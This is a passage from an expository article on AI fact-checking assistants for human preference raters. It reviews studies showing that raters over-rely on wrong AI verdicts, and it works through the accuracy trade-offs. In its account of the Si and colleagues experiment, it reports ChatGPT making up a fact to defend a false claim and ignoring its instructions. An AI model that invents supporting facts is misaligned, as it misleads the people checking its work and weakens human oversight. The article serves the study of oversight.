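3. It selects the most relevant quotations from the snippets. In the example, a review article gives 5 to 50 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of fresh strawberries, a health page gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg, and a US government food database gives 58.8 mg per 100 g.
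4. It writes a short explanation for each claim, cites the quotations by number, and rates the claim. In the example, it compares 58.8 mg with 40 mg and rates the second claim accurate.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it does.

The system runs this process 50 times on the same sentence. A program then discards any run that breaks a formatting rule. Every quotation must appear word for word in the search results, every explanation must cite at least one quotation, and the model can't list a quotation that it never cites. On average, about 33 of the 50 runs pass. The final verdict is the most common one among the passing runs, and the confidence is the share of those runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 31 of 33 runs return "Accurate", the confidence is 94%.

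A reward model picks the best run from those that reached the majority verdict, and the rater sees only that run. Even if a third of the runs disagreed, the rater would see none of their reasoning. Someone who saw the confidence figure would know that some runs disagreed but not why.

### Where the steps fail

The automatic check on quotations rules out invented ones, which language models do produce, but it can't confirm anything else. Jain and colleagues told raters that the quoted text was guaranteed to come from the web page but might still be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant", and that some claims might be missing.

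Suppose the checker receives Answer A from the canal example, with its false opening date. If it extracts the claims about the ceremony and the shorter voyage but leaves out the date, it may find good evidence for both and return "Accurate". Each step would look sound, and a rater could spot the problem only by comparing the extracted claims with the original sentence.

Even if the checker extracts the date, its search may return an inaccurate web page that gives 1859 as the opening year, and the quotation will pass the automatic check because it matches the page. Menick and colleagues considered restricting GopherCite to a list of trusted sites, but pointed out that even Wikipedia contains errors and that no list would cover every claim. A search can also miss evidence. The human raters in the DeepMind study were told to count a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it.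 Under a rule like that, a checker that searches too little can accept false claims.

A genuine quotation from a good source may also be about something other than the claim, like the passage on the start of digging in 1859. The checker quotes from short snippets, which increases this risk because a snippet may leave out the sentence that makes the difference clear.

Finally, the checker can draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. In the strawberry example, the review article gives a range for vitamin C that starts at 5 mg per 100 g. At that level, 100 g of strawberries would supply only an eighth of the daily requirement. The model based its conclusion on the higher figure from the food database and didn't mention the range when it rated the amount. The verdict is probably still right for typical strawberries, but a rater who saw only "Accurate" and the displayed 95% confidence wouldn't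 know that the model's evidence was mixed.

Repeating the process 50 times reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't help much when the same misleading page turns up every time. Jain and colleagues found that confidence was fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts with higher confidence were right correspondingly more often. The checker agreed with the reference label on 87.7% of the 1,918 test sentences, which leaves about 236 errors. Its accuracy was only 60.5% on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, which accounts for about 111 of those errors. More than half of the errors, about 125, still occurred when its confidence was above 62%.

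### Accuracy and cost compared with people

Jain and colleagues took inspiration from SAFE, a system that Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. SAFE splits a long answer into single facts, rewrites each to make sense on its own, and drops those that aren't relevant to the question. It then runs Google searches on each remaining fact and decides whether the results support it.

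Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's ratings of about 16,000 facts with ratings that paid annotators had given the same facts for an earlier dataset. SAFE and the annotators agreed on 72% of the facts. Wei and colleagues then researched 100 randomly chosen disagreements themselves and judged that SAFE was right in 76 and the annotators in 19. Checking an answer cost about $0.19 with SAFE and $4 with human annotators.

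Based on these figures, SAFE would be right about 93% of the time and the annotators about 77% if every rating they agreed on was correct. Both numbers are probably too high, because SAFE and the annotators must sometimes have made the same mistake, and nobody rechecked the facts they agreed on. The comparison also somewhat favoured SAFE, because the annotators worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could use the whole web. An annotator who followed the instructions could therefore be marked wrong about a fact missing from Wikipedia.

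The cost advantage is more convincing, though $0.19 is much more than the fraction of a cent that Lambert gives for an ordinary AI judgement, because a fact-check needs many searches and model calls. The DeepMind assistant runs the whole process 50 times per sentence, so its accuracy shouldn't be paired with SAFE's price.

The DeepMind checker also did much better than the unassisted participants on the same sentences, even when the participants' answers were combined by majority vote (80.6%). Three trained fact-checkers set each reference label by majority vote. The test set excluded any sentence that even one of them thought didn't need assessment, so it contained fewer borderline cases than a rater would see in ordinary answers.

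Accuracy on single sentences also doesn't carry over directly to preference labels. For a pair of answers with three factual sentences each, a checker with an independent 87.7% chance of being right about each sentence would get all six right only about 45% of the time. Many of its mistakes wouldn't change which answer was judged better, and errors in the same answer are unlikely to be fully independent. But a rater who relies on the checker would often be given at least one wrong verdict.

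### Factuality graders at OpenAI

AI developers also use automated checkers to measure how often their models make factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader with web access that looks for major and minor errors in answers to typical ChatGPT questions. To test it, people independently judged the claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

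In this test, people judged claims that the grader had already extracted, so the test couldn't detect errors that the grader overlooked when it split up the answer. OpenAI also doesn't report how many disagreements it inspected, or whether the people inspecting them had seen the grader's reasons, which could have influenced them.

The 75% is also hard to interpret beside the grader's results. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the system card, gives these figures:

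| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The 25% disagreement between people and the grader is more likely to come from a sample with an unusually large share of disputed claims than from an ordinary sample. The grader marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims as incorrect, so even if people had rejected every one of its objections in an ordinary sample, that would explain only about half of the disagreement. The rest would have to be claims that the grader accepted and people marked wrong, which doesn't fit well with OpenAI's conclusion that the grader finds more errors. If the sample did contain more disputed claims than usual, the 75% agreement rate may understate how often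 the grader and people agree on ordinary answers, but it can't be converted into an error rate for the grader.

OpenAI used a simpler procedure for two public sets of questions that call for long answers. Its o3 model listed the factual claims in an answer, then checked them in batches of ten with a browser and marked each one true, false or unsure. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. This comparison required o3 to grade its own answers. A browser lets o3 correct many mistakes it would make from memory, but if it relied on an unreliable page when writing an answer, it could easily rely on the same page when checking that answer.

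In a later addendum to the system card, on sensitive conversations, OpenAI measured factual errors with SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short-answer questions. Grading a short answer against a known correct one is much easier than checking a paragraph using the open web. It also resembles a preference rater's work less, since raters usually have two long answers and no answer key.

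## What raters do with evidence, explanations and verdicts

A fact-checking assistant can produce search results, quotations, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence figure. The developer chooses how much of this to show raters, which affects their accuracy and speed. The main experiments on this choice used single claims rather than pairs of answers, so their results apply only indirectly to preference labels.

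### Passages compared with explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a dataset whose writers used Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool other people. Half of the claims were false, and checking each one took at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Voyager 2 is the only spacecraft to have visited, and Wikipedia then listed 14 moons.

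Each participant judged 20 claims. There were five groups of 16 people, and each group saw something different:

- the claim and nothing else
- the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, averaging 188 words each
- a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT wrote after receiving the same ten paragraphs
- two explanations from ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false
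- both the ten paragraphs and the single explanation

People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Si and colleagues had discouraged participants from searching the web, so this group was mostly guessing. Accuracy rose to 73% among people who saw the paragraphs and 74% among those who saw ChatGPT's explanation. People took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 minutes with the paragraphs.

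On those figures, explanations seem clearly better, since they gave the same accuracy in 40% of the time. But ChatGPT's verdict was right for only 78% of the claims, and raters' accuracy depended heavily on whether it was right:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
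| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two opposed explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. The 74% average doesn't show this over-reliance. It is also lower than ChatGPT's own 78%, so recording ChatGPT's verdicts unreviewed would have produced slightly more accurate labels than paying people to review them. At the rates in the table, raters reviewing 200 claims would correct about 15 of ChatGPT's 44 wrong verdicts but reject about 20 of its 156 right ones.

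Whether explanations or paragraphs give better accuracy depends on how often the assistant is right. If $p$ is the share of claims on which its verdict is right, the two displays give equal accuracy when

$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p) = 0.79p + 0.54(1-p)$$

which happens at $p \approx 0.70$. ChatGPT was right slightly more often than that, so the two groups ended up almost level. With a more accurate assistant, explanations would probably have come out ahead, and with a less accurate one, paragraphs would have. The calculation assumes that people would react to right and wrong explanations in the same way if the assistant's overall accuracy changed, which may not be true if they noticed the change.

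### How people caught wrong explanations

After each judgement, participants wrote down how they had made it. When participants who saw only an explanation rejected a wrong one, their most common reason (40.7% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then stated that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers can notice that mistake without outside knowledge. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their wrong explanations harder to catch.

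Showing participants two opposed explanations removed most of the over-reliance but also much of the benefit. Accuracy on the claims that ChatGPT's single explanation got wrong rose from 35% to 56%, while accuracy on the others fell from 87% to 73%. Participants mostly sided with whichever argument seemed stronger, and ChatGPT could write a strong argument for a false claim by making up a fact. For example, Joe Torre ranked fifth in baseball history for wins as a manager, but ChatGPT defended the false claim that he ranked third by simply stating that he did. In other cases, ChatGPT ignored its instructions and gave the same answer on both sides, which participants reasonably took as a sign that the other answer was hard to defend.

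Showing the paragraphs together with the explanation didn't solve the problem either. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation saved no time. When the explanation was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% on the same claims with paragraphs alone. That gap is uncertain with 16 people in each group, but it doesn't support the idea that raters will use the evidence to correct a bad explanation just because they can see both.

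For 18.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs returned by the search also left out at least one sentence that a reader needed. ChatGPT's accuracy on those claims was 67.6%, compared with 80.4% on the rest, and people in every assisted group did worse on them too. Some raters treated missing evidence as confirmation. One read about a couple of Bee Gees tours, found nothing about the eleven tours in the claim, and marked the false claim as true.

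### Ten displays of one fact-check

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest comparison of displays, in which they showed raters different parts of their fact-checking assistant's output. They divided participants from Prolific into ten non-overlapping groups of about 72 people, and each person rated about 36 sentences.

One group researched online without assistance. Another also saw the assistant's search results. A third received evidence-only assistance, which consisted of the search results and the quotations the assistant had selected. Six more groups saw different combinations of the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two complete fact-checks without confidence figures, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Every assisted group could still search the web.

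The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Current models are much better than that chatbot or the Gemini 1.5 Pro assistant, so the accuracy figures are dated. But people's reactions to a right or wrong verdict may have changed less.

The main analysis covered only the 280 difficult sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time. The researchers planned to accept the assistant's verdicts on the rest. A later section examines this arrangement, which eventually reached 91.3% accuracy. Unaided people were right more often than the assistant on the difficult sentences, so the experiment tested whether an assistant can help people who are already more accurate than it is.

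| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the assistant's verdict was right | When the assistant's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results alone | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
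| Two opposed fact-checks | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The "about 45%" is calculated from the other figures in its row. The paper gives two values for unaided accuracy, 69.3% in a chart caption and 67.3% in the statistical appendix. The lower one is probably correct, because the unaided results for right and wrong verdicts combine to about 67.4%. If the caption were correct, the gain from evidence would shrink from 6 percentage points to 4.

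Evidence-only assistance was the only display that beat unaided rating by a statistically significant margin, but the result isn't especially secure. Its p-value was 0.023, and a strict correction for comparing nine displays with the same unaided group would require a value below about 0.006. Evidence-only assistance was also significantly better than only two of the other displays, the opposed fact-checks and the verdict with a confidence figure. Jain and colleagues later repeated the evidence-only condition with 264 people, who averaged 75.1% on the same sentences, which makes it less likely that the original 73.3% was a fluke. But many of these people may have had practice from earlier rounds, and the repeat had no unaided group.

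### Why evidence did less harm than a verdict

When the assistant's verdict was right, people who saw the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, 8 points more than people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, slightly but not significantly more than the 61.5% for people without help. No other display in the experiment raised accuracy when the verdict was right without lowering it when the verdict was wrong.

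A likely reason is that the assistant sometimes reached a wrong verdict from good evidence. Suppose a response says the Suez Canal opened in 1859, and the assistant finds one passage saying that digging began in 1859 and another saying that the canal opened in 1869. A rater who sees only the passages can still work out the right date, but one who also sees the verdict "Accurate" may stop reading after the first passage.

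Jain and colleagues divided the sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was right, not by whether its quotations were sound. They acknowledge that some quotations behind a wrong verdict may have been correct and useful. The 64.0% figure therefore combines sentences with good evidence and sentences with misleading evidence. Raters may have done considerably worse on the misleading ones than they would have unaided.

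Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts as well as the quotations had the highest accuracy when the assistant was right, at 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, as did raters who saw the verdict and its confidence figure without reasons. Showing the verdict alone also lowered accuracy when the assistant was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. As in the experiment by Si and colleagues, the raters who gained most when the assistant was right also lost most when it was wrong.

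By the same calculation as before, full reasoning and verdicts would give better accuracy than evidence alone if the assistant were right more than about 74% of the time, which is close to the 70% threshold in the ChatGPT experiment. The assistant's accuracy on these 280 sentences was well below 74%, so evidence alone should have done better, and it did. Jain and colleagues also report that some of the fuller displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where the assistant was more confident, which fits the same pattern.

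Jain and colleagues tried showing raters verdicts when the assistant was confident and evidence when it wasn't, and found no improvement. On the sentences where verdicts helped raters most, the assistant was more accurate by itself than the raters were with its help. A developer interested only in accuracy would have no reason to ask a rater about those sentences.

The two opposed fact-checks didn't cause over-reliance, but they also didn't help when the assistant was right. Jain and colleagues point out that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and that this group had twice as much text to read as any other. Participants may have ignored it. Preference raters could face a similar problem, because fact-checks of two answers with several claims each would give them even more to read.

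### Why assistance saved time in one study and added it in another

In the DeepMind study, every form of assistance made people take longer per sentence. Search results alone slowed them the most, and quotations also slowed them a lot. Jain and colleagues suggest that people with only search results read them closely, and that people with quotations more often followed the links to the original pages. Showing a confidence figure also seemed to add time, although one might expect people to use it as a shortcut.

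The two studies measured different savings, so this result is compatible with the 1.01 minutes that Si and colleagues recorded for explanations. In the ChatGPT experiment, explanations saved time compared with reading ten Wikipedia paragraphs. The unaided group had nothing to read and weren't supposed to look anything up, so they gave their impressions, much as a rater does when labelling without checking. Unaided participants in the DeepMind study did their own research, as a rater does for a verified label. The assisted groups could do that research too, so the assistant's output often added reading before or after their searches.

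The claims also differed. Those in the ChatGPT experiment made sense on their own, and a few sentences from Wikipedia were enough to settle them. The DeepMind sentences came from longer chatbot answers about whatever users had asked. A representative example is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", which a rater can't check without first finding out that "these elements" are phosphorus and nitrogen. The timing comparison also covered only sentences the assistant was unsure about, where the evidence was more likely to be thin or conflicting.

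ChatGPT's explanation was a single paragraph, and anyone who believed it had no need to look further. The DeepMind assistant's output appeared in a box with warnings, links and sections that raters could expand. The DeepMind participants had been told to spend more time on fewer sentences, and they worked for a set period, so finishing a sentence quickly only brought up the next one. People in the ChatGPT experiment had 20 claims to check and could finish sooner by working faster.

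The ten groups in the DeepMind study averaged 14.2 ratings an hour overall, or one every 4.2 minutes. The later evidence-only round averaged 14.8 an hour, or one every 4.1 minutes. The unaided first round was much faster, at about 25 an hour, but it included easy sentences, so the difference doesn't measure how much time the assistant adds.

An assistant's effect on how long preference rating takes depends on what raters would otherwise do. If they currently choose on impression, reading the assistant's output will probably slow them down, and the developer pays for that extra time to get more accurate ratings. If they already research the claims, an assistant saves time only if it replaces some of that research. Raters can skip research most easily when the assistant gives a verdict, but that is also when they are most likely to accept its mistakes.

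Across all five groups, Si and colleagues found almost no relationship between how long participants took and how accurate they were. Among the 16 people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation, those who took longer tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.54), but the group is too small for much confidence in the result. Perhaps people who were already struggling spent longer on each claim.

### Paying for accuracy

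Raters might accept wrong verdicts because they have little reason to check them. To test this, Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right.

The bonus had little effect on overall accuracy. Unaided raters scored 68.9% with it and 67.3% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But they improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the assistant got wrong. These sentences tended to be harder for people too, so the bonus may have encouraged more effort where it was most useful. When both groups were offered the bonus, raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters.

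Evidence-only assistance also looked less useful when correct answers earned a bonus. People who had it scored 72.4% with the bonus, compared with 68.9% for unaided people, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. The assisted groups with a bonus did the task a week after the unaided one, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that paying raters for correct answers would make it safe to show them verdicts.

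### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues ran another round after many people in the pool had gained experience from this task and from other teams' fact-checking work. This time participants covered all 1,918 sentences, in four groups averaging 471 people each. Individual accuracy without assistance was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, it was 74.1%, up from 67.3%.

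Practised raters without an assistant were about as accurate on the difficult sentences as less experienced raters had been with evidence alone (73.3%). Evidence no longer significantly improved the practised raters' accuracy, and the assistant's full output, including its confidence figure, lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0%. Because these raters were better to begin with, right verdicts could help them less and wrong ones could hurt them more. In the earlier round, the full output had done no overall harm because its gains when the assistant was right roughly balanced its losses when it was wrong.

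Practice may explain only part of the improvement. People who were bad at the task or disliked it may have been less likely to return. The four groups also averaged only 13 ratings an hour, about half the pace of the first round, so some of the gain may have come from more careful work. Three of the four groups had assistance, which slows people down, so the unaided group's pace may have changed less. Participants could also take part in more than one group this time, and some people working unaided may have learned good search habits from using the assistant earlier.

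Whatever caused the improvement, a developer can't test an assistant once on new recruits and assume the result will last. Preference raters often work on the same kind of task for months. An assistant that helps them in the first week could distract them later, and some of the money for building it might be better spent on training them. Jain and colleagues suggest designing assistants that also teach raters how to check claims.

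### Using evidence to test the assistant

Evidence can also help a rater decide whether to believe the assistant. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this with 208 people from Prolific. Each person saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, each with a true-or-false verdict and a certainty figure from an AI system built on Qwen2.5, a fairly small open model. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of what made the system more or less certain. The rest saw only the verdict and certainty restated in a sentence. Everyone could click to reveal the two documents the system had used.

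Participants chose whether to use the system's verdict or do more research. The researchers originally planned to ask whether each claim was true, with no time limit, but changed the design after an early trial in which people often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The final version allowed five minutes per claim, partly to discourage this. The trial was small, but it suggests that some raters will make up their own minds and treat the assistant's conclusion as unnecessary when the evidence is close at hand and they are not rushed.

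In the main experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues report that only 10% to 28% of people clicked in earlier studies of AI answers with links to outside pages. The difference is probably largely because participants had the text on the same screen and had to decide whether to rely on the AI, not just find an answer.

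Seeing an explanation made people less likely to open every document. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the certainty. Some may have used the explanation to find the relevant document and skipped the other. Others may have accepted the explanation without checking it.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The system judged the claim false, with only 31% certainty. According to its explanation of the verdict, the claim distorted a quotation, and the original went on to say that a well-placed windmill could generate that much energy within three years. A participant could quickly confirm this in the document. The explanation of the certainty was much less helpful, because it treated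 the words "never generate" in the document as partial support for the claim, although the document had quoted them only to correct them. Someone who compared this explanation with the document could see that the system had misread the document.

One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic, and others became suspicious when an explanation didn't match the documents. Overall, participants accepted the system's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Adding either kind of explanation did not significantly change how often they accepted wrong verdicts.

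Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations closely tied to accessible evidence need not increase over-reliance. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group without access to the documents, so it can't show that the documents protected people. It also had no group without AI verdicts, so it can't show whether people did worse than they would have unaided. Participants could also avoid a wrong verdict by choosing to do more research, which is easier than finding the right answer. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people had to decide between true and false, and those who had both Wikipedia paragraphs and a wrong explanation chose the wrong answer 57% of the time.

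A preference rater usually has to choose an answer too. If a rater distrusts the assistant's verdict on the canal date but doesn't find the correct date, the label may be no better than a guess. Letting raters mark a pair as unresolved would keep some of these guesses out of the training data, but someone would then have to spend more time on the pair or discard it.

People who trusted the AI system more were less likely to say they had used the documents. The correlation was weak (−0.29), and it doesn't show whether trust made people check less or checking made them trust less. Either way, the people most inclined to follow a wrong verdict were probably not the ones who used the documents most.

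Raters who check claims against evidence also have to judge the evidence. Warren and colleagues deliberately left out the sources' names and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Many participants still wanted to know where the text came from, and some tried to work it out from the style and format. Several took statistics as a sign of credibility, even though they couldn't tell from the documents whether the numbers came from a trustworthy source. The DeepMind assistant gave a web address with each quotation, which lets raters consider who published it but also gives them one more thing to check.

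## Why raters follow a wrong assistant, and what reduces it

An assistant that misleads raters when it is wrong can still be worth using if it is right often enough. How often it must be right depends on how much raters gain from its right answers and lose from its wrong ones.

### How accurate an assistant has to be

Let $a$ be the share of items on which the assistant is right. The overall accuracy of the raters who use it is

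$$a\,q_1 + (1-a)\,q_0$$

where $q_1$ is the raters' accuracy when the assistant is right and $q_0$ is their accuracy when it is wrong. On the difficult sentences in the DeepMind experiment, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, and raters with evidence-only assistance scored 79.3% when it was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. The formula gives 0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 = 73.3%, which matches the overall accuracy that Jain and colleagues reported.

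Now suppose that, compared with working unaided, raters gain $g$ percentage points when the assistant is right and lose $l$ points when it is wrong. The gains and losses cancel out when $ag = (1-a)l$, so the break-even accuracy is

$$a = \frac{l}{g+l}$$

DeepMind's raters who saw the assistant's full reasoning and verdicts gained 14.7 points when it was right and lost about 16.5 when it was wrong, so it had to be right more than 53% of the time to help them. It was right more often than that, and they scored 2.5 points higher than unaided raters overall, though that difference could easily be chance. Raters who saw only the evidence did slightly better than unaided raters even when the assistant's verdict was wrong, so evidence alone had no such threshold in this experiment.

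A developer could also skip the raters and simply record the assistant's verdicts. Paying raters to use the assistant gives more accurate labels than this only if they correct more of its wrong verdicts than they reject of its right ones, which means that $(1-a)q_0$ has to exceed $a(1-q_1)$. This is true when

$$a < \frac{q_0}{q_0+(1-q_1)}$$

For the display with full reasoning and verdicts, the limit is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.14), or about 76%. So raters who see it beat both unaided raters and the assistant only when the assistant's accuracy is between roughly 53% and 76%.

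If the assistant improved until it was right 95% of the time and raters responded to it as before, raters with the full output would be right 84% of the time, and raters with evidence alone about 79%. The verdicts would help raters more than they do now, but the developer would get 95% accuracy by using the assistant without raters. Real raters might do worse than this, because the few items the assistant gets wrong are probably hard for people too, and raters may stop checking an assistant that is almost always right.

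### Results from eight sets of tasks

The DeepMind figures come from one kind of task. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people judged 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items included factual questions, puzzles, chatbot messages that might be deceptive, and household tasks that a robot should perhaps refuse. At least three people judged each item with each kind of assistance, and at least three without any. The most common answer in each case counted as the committee's answer.

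Some raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and each with a short rationale. For other raters, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest for the rater to answer. These raters could also edit the filled-in answers.

Committees were right 62.5% of the time without assistance, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. These overall changes are small because losses on some items offset gains on others. With candidate answers, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong when tested by itself, and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right. With subtasks, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Gemini got wrong, and rose by 11.5 points on items it got right.

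The table applies the two formulas to these results and to the earlier ones. All the thresholds are calculated from the published accuracies.

| What raters saw | Gain when the AI was right | Loss when the AI was wrong | AI accuracy above which raters beat unaided raters | AI accuracy below which raters beat the AI | Actual AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's explanation (Si and colleagues) | 26 points | 14 points | 35% | 73% | 78% |
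| Full reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | 15 points | 16 points | 53% | 76% | 60.5% |
| Candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | 7 points | 16 points | 69% | 56% | 65% |
| Subtasks (Shi and colleagues) | 12 points | 14 points | 56% | 67% | 63% |

ChatGPT's explanations have a low break-even point because the unaided raters in that experiment were mostly guessing. For candidate answers, the two ranges don't overlap. If raters responded the same way to a more accurate model, the model would do better alone by the time its suggestions helped them. Subtasks did slightly better, and committees that used them scored about one point higher than Gemini alone, but this required three people to work on every item.

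These comparisons have several weaknesses. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. They also paired each method with a different model, so a difference in results could come from either. On the cultural-knowledge questions, the program that read the answers at first discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ones because of how people had typed them, but almost none from raters with subtasks. Before the researchers fixed this, it accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on those questions.

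Neither assistant could search the web. On 300 factual questions from a benchmark for search, candidate answers lowered committee accuracy by 26.3 points. This set alone lowered the overall figure by about 2 points. Across the other seven sets combined, accuracy was about a point higher with candidate answers than with no assistance. When Shi and colleagues tested the models alone, the models could search for these questions and the cultural ones. An item that "the AI got right" may therefore be one where the assistant, without search, gave the rater bad advice.

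Still, these problems probably don't explain the whole drop on items the AI got wrong. The drop appears with both methods, and it remains when every dataset has equal weight and the comparison is between individual raters instead of committees.

In one dataset of preference labels, raters chose between two chatbot replies, and the reference label was the choice of the person who had originally talked to the chatbot. On the half of the pairs set aside for testing, committees agreed with that person 46% of the time without assistance, 50% with candidate answers and 45% with subtasks, all close to the 50% expected by chance. The raters didn't see the earlier conversation, so these figures are weak evidence about whether assistance improves preference labels.

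One pair from this dataset shows how an assistant can mislead a whole committee. A user asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these points resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The user preferred that reply, as did all three unassisted raters. One of Gemini's subtasks was to decide whether the reply's ending contained an invented or irrelevant reference, and Gemini had already filled in "yes". All three raters with subtasks chose the other reply, and so did all three with candidate answers. The movie had presumably come up earlier in the conversation, but the raters couldn't check this. More raters wouldn't have corrected the error if they had all received the same objection.

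### Checking as a choice about effort

A rater can accept an assistant's verdict in a second, but checking it can take minutes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. On this view, people follow wrong advice because checking doesn't seem worth the effort, and designers can reduce this by making checks easier or correct answers more valuable.

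Suppose a rater's time is worth $15 an hour and each correct judgement earns a 50-cent bonus. At the pace of DeepMind's first unaided round, checking a sentence takes 2.4 minutes, or 60 cents of the rater's time. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time and a check catches three-quarters of its errors, checking corrects a wrong answer 7.5% of the time and earns the rater slightly under 4 cents on average. Even if the assistant is wrong 40% of the time, a check earns only 15 cents. The rater therefore has good reason to accept every verdict, although the developer may value a correct label at much more than 50 cents.

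Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account by asking people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions, including cases where those people would have done no better unaided.

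The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions. Following a marked path is much quicker than solving a maze that size. When the researchers instead wrote the path out as a list of moves ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents instead of one cent.

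In another version, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw this version. The design would also be difficult to copy in fact-checking. The maze program had the exact location of every wall, whereas a fact-checker that could reliably mark where its reasoning went wrong could usually correct its own verdict.

A bonus for correct answers had less effect in the DeepMind experiment, where raters who saw verdicts still over-relied on them. More effort usually helps people find their way out of a maze, but a rater who searches harder may keep finding the same misleading page.

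### Explanations that raters can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation lets people and an AI together do better than either alone only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. In their view, it doesn't have to describe how the AI reached that answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take hours to find but only moments to confirm.

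Many explanations don't help the reader check whether the AI is right. If an AI calls a product review fake and highlights the words that influenced it most, the reader learns something about the AI but still can't tell whether the review is fake. For a simple factual question, such as when the Suez Canal opened, the reader can check the AI's answer against a quotation from a trusted source.

Even a good check may be able to confirm a claim but not refute it. Fok and Weld point out that if a suggested path through a maze hits a wall, another path may still work. Similarly, a rater who finds that a quotation doesn't support a claim hasn't learned that the claim is false.

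To support their view, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five results where it did, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with the AI's answer and confidence figure as with an explanation. This split may partly reflect how Fok and Weld sorted the results, because they decided which explanations allowed verification and could see the outcomes when they did. They also classified two experiments with multiple-choice questions about long texts differently. People read fixed arguments in one and could question the model in the other. That may be a real difference, but the overall result depends heavily on individual decisions like this one.

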